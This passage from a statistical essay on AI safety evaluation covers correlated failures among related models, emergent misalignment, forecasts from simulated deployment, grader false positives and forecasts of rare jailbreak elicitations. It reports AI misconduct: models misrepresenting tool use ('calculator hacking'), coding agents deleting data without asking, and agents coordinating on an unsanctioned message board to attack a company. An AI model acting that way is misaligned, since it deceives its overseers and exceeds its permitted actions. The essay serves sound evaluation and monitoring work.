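The bound no longer applies if the developer trains a replacement, even with the same data and code. The jailbreak study compared pairs of models on 91 attack templates. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. A developer who replaces the base model should therefore search for jailbreaks again instead of relying on the old list.

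A claim about one model can also be wrong if the developer used the test results to choose that model. Suppose ten runs each produce a model with a 0.1% failure rate, and the developer tests each model on 3,000 random prompts. Each model has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 40%. A developer who releases a model that showed no failures and quotes the usual bound ignores the other nine tests. Testing the chosen model on 3,000 fresh prompts fixes this, because its chance of showing no failures is again 5%. The same problem and fix apply when the developer chooses among checkpoints of one run.

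## Related models as observations

Supporting a claim about AI models in general requires testing many models, just as supporting a claim about a training recipe requires many runs. But the models available for testing are not independent, because a few developers make most of them and many share starting weights or training text. Anyone who says "none of eight models failed" or "larger models fail more" is treating each model as one observation, so either statement can be based on far fewer independent observations than it seems to be.

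### How models come to share failures

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are the most closely related, since they all inherit what the base learned. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, such models had much more similar weaknesses than models from separate pretraining runs.

Models built on different base models can still share training data, because developers collect much of the same public text. Developers also tend to reuse their safety training and graders across products and versions. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can link models from different developers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation.

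Grouping models by company can miss a relationship between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer. The two models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

### What "none of eight models failed" shows

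Suppose a tester tries enough prompts on each of eight models to reveal a certain fault if it is present, and finds it in none. If the claim covers only those eight models, they are a fixed level and it doesn't matter how they are related. If the claim is about models in general, the 95% upper bound on the share with the fault would be 31% if the eight were independent.

Suppose four of the models come from one developer and two each from two others. If each developer's models either all have the fault or all lack it, the tester has three observations and the bound is 63%. With a correlation of 0.6 within developers, the design effect is 2.2, so the eight models count as about 3.6 independent ones and the bound is roughly 56%. A ninth clean model from a fourth developer would lower the bound to about 50%, while a ninth from the largest developer would barely change it.

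Related models may have similar overall failure rates, and they may also fail on the same prompts. The bound depends only on the similarity in overall rates, which limits what we can learn from them about new models. Failures on the same prompts matter when one model is supposed to catch another's failures. If two models each fail on 1% of prompts independently, both fail on 0.01% of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, both fail on about 0.5%, or 50 times as many. Most published measurements concern failures on the same prompts.

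### How similar models' errors are

Kim and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's Helm (71 models). They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with the 13% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On Helm it was 60%, compared with 33%.

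Sharing a company or an architecture explained part of this agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by a further 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and in a third dataset, on screening job applicants, it had no significant effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on Helm.

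The accuracy result may reflect which questions accurate models get wrong, rather than good models becoming alike. Accurate models are marked wrong mostly on the hardest questions, including any with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and all models tend to give the same answer to those questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers the same, although some are closer to correct.

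These estimates may also be less precise than reported. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so the pairs are not independent. The published standard error for a shared company on Hugging Face is only 0.3 points, so the analysis probably treated every pair as independent.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found almost no family effect when they asked 15 open models 529 questions that required estimating quantities that are hard to look up. The models' average errors on each question had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for pairs from different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Adjusting for extreme quantities and for all the models' tendency to overestimate small numbers and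 underestimate large ones reduced the overall correlation to between 0.60 and 0.69.

This result conflicts less with the leaderboard findings than it seems to, because a family effect can add little correlation when all models already err in the same direction on the same questions. Pairs from the same generation of a family were more highly correlated, at 0.871 against 0.824 (p = 0.02), but the list of models suggests there were only six such pairs, all from Alibaba's Qwen family. Fortuna and Bertalanič also looked for mistakes in the answer key and flagged 29 questions. In the four cases they could check independently, the models were right and the key was wrong. Removing all 29 questions changed the shared error only slightly, so mistakes in the key explain little of the correlation here.

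One can also infer how similar models are without knowing who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of responses with a file-compression program. Texts with common patterns compress better together than apart, so the extra reduction in size indicates how similar the models' writing is. The researchers compared the result with that for scrambled versions of the same texts, to remove similarity due only to how often each character occurs.

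Tieman and Markou then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, corrected for chance. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They computed the interval for each benchmark by resampling whole models instead of pairs, which accounts for the overlap between pairs, and then averaged the results over the ten benchmarks. The association was weak. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four, and even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

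All three studies concern wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. Helping with a crime is a different kind of failure, and safety training may either spread such failures across a developer's products or remove them.

### Evidence from safety failures

The jailbreak study measured a real safety failure in related models, but only in small models from a single collection. Schreiber and Goldstein's data include 12 open models from four families. Averaging over seeds gives one emergent-misalignment effect per model, in points on their alignment scale. These 12 effects are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation within families.

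The estimate is 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.97, so these data are compatible with almost any degree of similarity within model families. Without the two DeepSeek models, the estimate falls to 0.10. Sharing a base did not guarantee similar effects, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had an effect of 3.74 and its base version had an effect of 1.82.

In one study, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned. If the models are treated as independent observations, the 95% lower bound on the share of models that are susceptible is 78%. If models in the same family always behave alike, the study has only four observations, one per family, and the bound falls to 47%.

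### Do larger models become more misaligned?

Schreiber and Goldstein added OpenAI's GPT-4o to the 12 open models and compared the size of the effect with parameter count. They report a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012) across the 13 models. Recalculating it from the published effects gives 0.79, or 0.75 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or differences between model families could be driving the result.

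Three simple methods can test this. The first is to average related models in stages. The tester starts with one value per model, so that seeds don't count as separate models, then averages models of the same size within a family, and finally averages each family into one value. The second is to repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time. The third is to compare models only within families, by subtracting the family's average from each model's size and effect. The table applies these methods to the published effects, using the logarithm of size and treating GPT-4o as its own family.

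| Analysis | Observations | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per model | 13 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| One value per family and size | 9 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| One value per family | 5 | 0.89 | 0.045 |
| Without the GPT-OSS family | 11 | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| Without the Llama family | 9 | 0.78 | 0.013 |
| Without the Qwen family | 9 | 0.77 | 0.015 |
| Without GPT-4o | 12 | 0.74 | 0.006 |
| Without the DeepSeek family | 11 | 0.61 | 0.047 |
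| Without DeepSeek and GPT-4o | 10 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Within families only | 13 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The correlation depends heavily on the DeepSeek models and GPT-4o, though it stays positive without them. Removing DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, the two models that the researchers named, leaves a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.03), because the DeepSeek base model is still in the data. Removing the base model as well lowers the correlation to 0.49. A test for undue influence should therefore drop whole families of related models.

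Comparing models within a family is the most informative because it holds constant whatever a developer does to all its models. Only Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS include more than one size, since both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters. In all three families, larger models tended to have larger effects. The effect grows by an estimated 0.74 points for a tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 1.73. If size made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing an increase in all three families.

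The correlation was stronger after the medical training, at 0.90. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to insecure code, but the study reused the same open models, so the test added no new families. Each model's results in the two tests are also related. On a separate measure, whether training made the model less truthful, ten of the 12 models had the same outcome in both.

### Why a slope can survive clustering

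Clustering does less harm to a comparison between large and small models than to an average over models. The reason lies in how a regression slope uses the data. The slope of y on x is

b = Σ(x_i − x̄)y_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)².

If relatives have correlated residuals (the part of y that x doesn't explain), each pair of relatives adds to the slope's variance in proportion to (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄). When a family's models are all large or all small, these products are positive and accumulate. When each family has both, positive and negative products largely cancel. With families of m models each, the variance is

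Var(b) = [σ²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y],

where σ² is the variance of the residuals, ρ_x is the correlation of x within families and ρ_y that of the residuals. The second bracket is the design effect for a slope, and it is large only if both correlations are.

Suppose each family has four models and ρ_y is 0.5. If x is a company policy that applies to every model in the family, ρ_x is 1 and the design effect is 2.5. If x is model size and ρ_x is 0.2, the design effect is 1.3. If every family has the same four sizes, ρ_x is −1/3 and the design effect is 0.5, so the comparison is more precise than it would be with unrelated models.

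The families in the 13-model comparison differ in size, but the same calculation gives a design effect of at most 1.34, even if ρ_y is 1. A design effect of 1.34 would widen the error bar on the slope by 16%. For the published correlation of 0.67, the p-value would then rise from 0.012 to about 0.03 if the degrees of freedom are still based on 13 models, or 0.06 if they are based on five families.

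The formula corrects the error bar but not a bias in the slope, because it assumes that family effects are unrelated to model size. If DeepSeek's models are vulnerable because of its training methods rather than their size, its very large models will still make size look harmful. Comparisons within families avoid this bias, so their weaker result deserves more attention than the small design effect.

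### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models with higher initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 and p = 0.002. They do not state the number of observations, but a correlation of −0.60 has a p-value of about 0.04 with 12 observations and 0.002 with 23 or 24. According to an appendix, 23 combinations of model and seed had available data, so the analysis probably treated each seed as a separate observation.

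Both seeds of a model begin from the same initial score, so ρ_x is 1 and the full design effect applies. Among the 11 models with two seeds, the emergent-misalignment effects correlate at 0.92 across seeds. If the deterioration is about as consistent across seeds, the design effect is 1.9 and the 23 observations are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The p-value is then close to 0.04, before accounting for model families.

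The correlation may also be partly an artefact. If deterioration means the final score minus the initial one, the initial score enters both variables. If the final scores were unrelated to the initial scores but equally spread out, the correlation between the initial score and the change would be −0.71, even with no tendency for well-aligned models to be more fragile. So even a real −0.60 would be weak evidence for the claim.

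The researchers' own check supports this caution. Initial alignment did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). The researchers suggest that well-aligned models may lose more alignment under any fine-tuning.

### Family effects and family trees

With more models, a tester can model families directly instead of averaging or dropping them. A model with family random effects gives each family its own shift, drawn from a common distribution:

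y_ij = a + b × x_ij + u_j + e_ij,

where u_j is the shift for family j and e_ij is what is peculiar to model i in that family. The estimate of b combines the slope within families with the slope between family averages. For emergent misalignment these are 0.74 and 1.96 points per tenfold increase in size. Combining them makes sense only if both measure the same thing.

Linguists have found cases where the correlation between language families differs sharply from the correlation within them. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, examined the claim that languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, ignoring families, the correlation was 0.39. When he split each value into a family part and a language part, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, so the pattern disappeared among related languages. A correlation across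 AI models could likewise disappear among related models if developers of large models also train differently from other developers.

Separating the two levels takes a lot of data. Jäger's other example looks at whether languages with prefixes also have prepositions. Even with 422 languages, the estimated within-family correlation was 0.50 with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98, so 13 models can't be expected to give a more precise estimate.

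Jäger notes that family effects treat all relatives as equally close. Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek, yet all three belong to one family. Likewise, two fine-tunes of one base model are closer to each other than two generations of a developer's models are. A family tree can represent these differences. One common model sets the correlation between two members to e^(−λt), where t is the length of the path between them along the branches and λ sets how fast the correlation falls as t grows. With λ = 1, paths of 0.1, 1 and 3 give correlations of 0.90, 0.37 and 0.05. The regression then uses these correlations in place of a single ρ for each family.

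The idea goes back to a 1985 paper by the biologist Joseph Felsenstein, who showed that tests that treat related species as independent overstate their significance. His method compares the two branches at each split in the tree. The difference between two sister species reflects only what changed after they separated, so it is independent of the differences at other splits. A tree with n species gives n − 1 such differences, and the researcher scales them by branch length and uses them in a regression. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version are the same size, so comparing them gives no information about the effect of size.

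*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists spent four decades trying to choose balanced samples with few or no closely related languages. This approach discards most of the data, and the remaining languages may still have undetected links. Testing one model per developer has the same drawbacks. Tree-based methods keep every observation and adjust the statistics to account for relatedness.

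The main difficulty for AI models is establishing the tree. Developers keep much of the lineage secret, and distillation joins branches that had separated, much as borrowing does between languages. A table of estimated similarities between models can replace the tree. Jäger's tree comes from comparing word lists, and it wrongly places Greek closest to the Germanic languages, but he uses it only as a guide to how similar languages are likely to be. Testers could use the compression measure of Tieman and Markou in the same way, after checking that it predicts shared safety failures and not just shared wrong answers. No tree can add missing families, so any comparison between families in the 13-model study still rests on five of them.

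## Estimating rates from deployment traffic

A developer with a chatbot already in use can estimate the next model's failure rate from real users' past conversations. Unlike a benchmark author, the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. But traffic is also clustered. Responses belong to conversations, which belong to users, and everything from the same week shares that week's news, software and instructions to the model.

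### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI published a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
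2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to look for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each tracked category, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

The target rate is per response in a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers only used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, programming tools, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover failures in those settings.

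The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier versions of GPT-5. An AI grader checked responses for 20 categories of failure, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and revised them in April, after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

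### Comparisons with simpler forecasts

The researchers compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes that every rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2. The other converts the failure rate on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models fail, into a rate for ordinary traffic, and covers only nine categories. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the observed rate.

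| Simpler forecast | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rates | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 0.66 |
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.047 |

Overall, the study found no support for the claim that the simulation predicts better than the previous model's rates do. The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed a lot, but partly because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong there. A developer also can't tell in advance which categories those will be.

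The p-values come from a score in which common failures count far more than rare ones. The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates depends on one category, invented facts, without which the total would favor the simulation. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for this category as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, and correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which raised the p-value for those forecasts from 0.006 to 0.047. They don't regard the result as confirmatory.

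Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, which the developer already knew. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeated GPT-5.2's rates.

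A typical forecast was still fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, so GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

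Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 responses, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four flags, and the exact 95% upper limit is about 5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues found the main cause by having GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Every regenerated response shared the faulty environment, so generating ten times as many would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the same wrong rate.

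An earlier forecast for the same model shows how much the pipeline matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected a lower rate in real use because other safeguards act on top of the model. The revised simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the rate measured after release was 63.4. The comparison is rough because the measurement methods may have changed in between.

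### Detection limits

The researchers also audited GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The overall chance of a miss is then at most 5% if each kind has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind that appears 20 times on average just meets this condition, so the detection threshold is 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%.

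The threshold assumes that ten appearances are enough for the audit, and there is little evidence for this. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and it was fairly common.

OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain no failures 37% of the time. Finding no failures in a sample of that size rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000.

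### Sixty forecasts from three releases

The 60 forecasts cover the same 20 categories in each of three releases, so categories and releases form a crossed design. The forecasts are not independent tests of the method, because the categories recur across releases and all the forecasts for one release share a model, a simulated environment and a period of traffic.

This affects what looks like the study's clearest success. In the categories that the challenging prompts cover, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. The researchers calculated their error bars as if the cases were independent, but rates tended to move together. Most rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Someone who knew only those three overall directions would have been right in 10 of the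 13 cases.

The simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong in five cases. These come from two categories, extremism (three cases) and violent wrongdoing (two). None of the models failed on the challenging prompts for extremism, so those prompts predicted no change in all three cases, which counts as an error. If the two methods were equally good and the five cases independent, the chance that all five would favor the simulation is 1 in 32. If each category counts once, the chance is 1 in 4.

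The release is the unit of replication for a claim about how well the method will forecast future releases. The study has three releases, and the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes for only one of them, GPT-5.4.

### Conversations and users

The error bars on the rates themselves are binomial and ignore clustering by conversation, user or week. This may be a mistake, depending on which rate the researchers want to estimate and how they drew the sample.

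The researchers drew user messages uniformly from a very large log. As with any random sample from a whole log, correlation within conversations and users matters little when estimating that period's rate per response. This helps because OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis, so the researchers may have had no way to group conversations by user.

User clustering matters much more when a developer collects many conversations from each of a few users. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study this for human ratings of AI responses, where many ratings are missing. Their estimator accounts for the missing ratings by using a model of the ratings and a model of which responses get rated. They show that its precision normally depends on the number of users, but can improve faster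 than that if each user supplies many responses that are only weakly related to each other.

OpenAI has since applied deployment simulation to a much smaller group of users, its own employees. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it regenerated the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. If all the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 29% to 70%.

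If 2,000 employees had supplied the tasks, each would have contributed 27 on average, and one person's unusual setup could have produced several flags. A design effect of about 3.5 would widen the interval enough to include zero reduction. The design effect for this comparison may be smaller because both models received the same tasks.

### Weeks

A binomial interval from two weeks of traffic applies only to those two weeks, but a forecast has to cover later weeks too. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed between adjacent ones. The change between deployments was larger only among the most variable quarter of categories.

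Some of this variation came from OpenAI rather than users, because it updated the instructions it gives its models during these deployments. Some is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample of 200,000 conversations covers about 14 weeks, or some 14,000 conversations a week if spread evenly. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear 1.4 times a week on average, and weekly counts of 0 or 3 would be unremarkable. To estimate the real variation between weeks, a tester has to subtract the variance expected from sampling, as with training runs.

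Even moderate variation between weeks can outweigh sampling error in a large sample. Suppose a failure has an average rate of 20 per 100,000, and its weekly rate has a standard deviation of 6 per 100,000. With 700,000 conversations split evenly between two weeks, the binomial standard error is 1.7 per 100,000. Variation between weeks contributes a standard error of 6/√2, or 4.2, which brings the combined standard error to 4.6. The design effect is 7.3, so the conversations provide about as much information about the long-run rate as 96,000 independent ones. The design effect is large even though the correlation between two conversations from the same week is only 0.000018, because each week contains 350,000 conversations.

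Collecting more conversations from the same fortnight could not bring the standard error below 4.2. Spreading the 700,000 conversations evenly over ten weeks would reduce it to 2.5. This assumes weeks vary independently around a stable average. If usage is drifting in one direction, older weeks bias the forecast, and Williams and colleagues suspect they would have done better using only the most recent traffic. A developer who does this has few weeks of data, and should widen the interval using an estimate of weekly variation from earlier deployments.

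### The test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators built it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. The team regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations.

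For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time. Old public conversations therefore provide some information about a new model's failures, but not enough to determine which of two models with similar rates fails more often.

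In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the observed rate. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks than in the rest, probably because most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

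Sheahan and Carroll also arrive at a limit of 0.003%, but they get it by applying the rule of three to a known failure in 100,000 conversations. The preregistered threshold of 0.003% refers to unknown failures that appear at least ten times in a sample seven times as large.

User clustering is a greater concern with WildChat than with ChatGPT's logs. The sample contains a tenth of the collection, so a user who contributed 200 conversations would have about 20 in the sample. Neither publication reports adjusting for this clustering. All the models also answered the same conversations, so one unusual group of conversations can distort every model's forecast.

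### False positives at low rates

All these forecasts and observed rates are based on flags from a grader, and when failures are rare, most flags can be false. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of acceptable responses. In a million responses, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 acceptable responses. About 91% of the flags are false, and the flag rate of 0.11% is 11 times the true failure rate.

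More traffic doesn't remove this error. With a million responses, the 95% interval for the flag rate is 0.104% to 0.117%, and more responses would only narrow it around 0.11%, far from the true rate of 0.01%. Running the same grader on each response again hardly helps either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. False flags also hide changes in the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the flag rate would rise only from 0.11% to 0.12%.

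A tester could subtract the false-positive rate, but would need to know it precisely. Suppose the grader flagged ten of 10,000 responses that people had checked and found acceptable. The exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0.048% to 0.184%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.06%.

Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If people review 200 of the 1,100 flags and confirm 18, an estimated 9% of the flags are real failures, with an exact interval of 5.4% to 13.9%. Multiplying that interval by the flag rate gives a failure rate between 0.006% and 0.015%. This excludes failures that the grader missed. Those are so rare among the unflagged responses that finding them usually takes weighted sampling.

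In deployment simulation, the same grader scores the simulated and the real traffic, so agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless answer, it does so in both, and the forecast looks accurate. A very low flag rate does limit how common false flags can be. The grader for extremism flagged 0.8 per 100,000 of GPT-5.2's responses, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can't have been much higher than that, though all of those flags could still be false.

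OpenAI's monitor for coding agents is an extreme example. Its highest severity level is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that, outside synthetic tests, every flag at this level has so far been a false positive. This is what one would expect from an imperfect grader if the true rate is close to zero.

### Failures shared by many copies

Many copies of a released model run at the same time, and the failure rate per copy doesn't show whether they will fail one by one or all together. Suppose a model has 1,000 deployments, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any given month. On average there will be one failure a month, however correlated the failures are.

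| Source of the failures | Correlation between copies | Chance of at least one failure in a month | Failures in a month that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails independently | 0 | 63% | usually 1 or 2 |
| In 1% of months, a trigger reaches all copies and makes a tenth of them fail | 0.1 | 1% | about 100 |
| In 0.1% of months, a trigger makes all copies fail | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A company that can repair only one failure at a time could cope with the first case but be overwhelmed in the last, even though the failure rate is the same in both.

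Copies of a model fail together when something reaches many of them at once, such as a faulty update, a web page that many agents read, or a jailbreak that spreads among users. If the copies receive unrelated inputs, their failures are independent given the model's failure rate, even though they share the same weights, just like one model's responses to randomly drawn prompts.

Whether failures are independent or shared also changes how tightly a record without failures bounds the failure rate. If failures are independent, one month without a failure in 1,000 deployments gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the monthly rate per deployment. If all deployments fail together, the month counts as only one observation, and the bound is 95%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 months without a failure, or 250 years, no matter how many copies run.

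When copies do fail together, the number of participants differs from the number of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The 700 participants belong to one incident, and a binomial interval around 700 in 1,200 would be meaningless because the agents coordinated with one another.

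## Estimating rates too low to count directly

Deployment simulation can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and counting failures by hand or with a grader soon becomes impractical below that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million random responses without a failure. Two methods can estimate such rates from less data. Extrapolation measures how prone each of a few hundred prompts is to causing a failure, then predicts how prone the worst prompt among many more would be. Amplification makes failures artificially common at a given prompt, then corrects for the increase. Neither method can replace the other, because extrapolation deals with differences between prompts and amplification deals with repeated responses to one prompt.

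### Extrapolating to the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every response the tester has seen was harmless.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which serves as a forecast for the worst of n prompts. The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three kinds of tail for such scores. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel kind, in which the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls exponentially:

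ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent is multiplied by two thirds, from −6 to −4, when the number of prompts increases tenfold, and the fitted line continues that pattern for each further tenfold increase. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst prompt is therefore about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, among 100,000.

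Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence that gives the answer, which takes much less compute than sampling and grading responses.

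The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders. Using more test prompts reduced the tail method's average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 22 with 1,000. The errors varied widely, with 72% of the forecasts within a factor of ten. If that share and the 1.7-order average refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

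In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the worst prompts had large elicitation probabilities, which left less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

The fitted tail can also give an estimate of the probability that at least one of n prompts causes a failure if each gets a single response. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, since many prompts with low elicitation probabilities can add up to a high risk. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

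### Independent draws of prompts

The method assumes that deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the test prompts. The experiments met this condition because the same model generated both sets from the same instructions. Real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model they target, and Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts in distribution.

Clustering can distort the forecast even if the mix of prompts stays the same. If 100,000 deployment prompts are copies of 10,000 originals, the worst is drawn from only 10,000 distinct prompts, so the forecast in the example should be 0.2% instead of 1.7%. Clustering in the test set is more dangerous because the fit depends on ten prompts. If all ten are variations on one template, the line describes only that template's tail.

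Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with roughly the same meaning and no jailbreak tricks. They estimated a failure rate for each of the 7,725 resulting prompts, then used a random 30% of the prompts, the evaluation set, to predict the worst rates among the other 70%. The predictions were good. But if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had rewordings in both groups, because the chance that all 25 missed the evaluation set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. A test for new requests would have to keep all the rewordings of each request in the same group.

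### Making failures common and correcting for it

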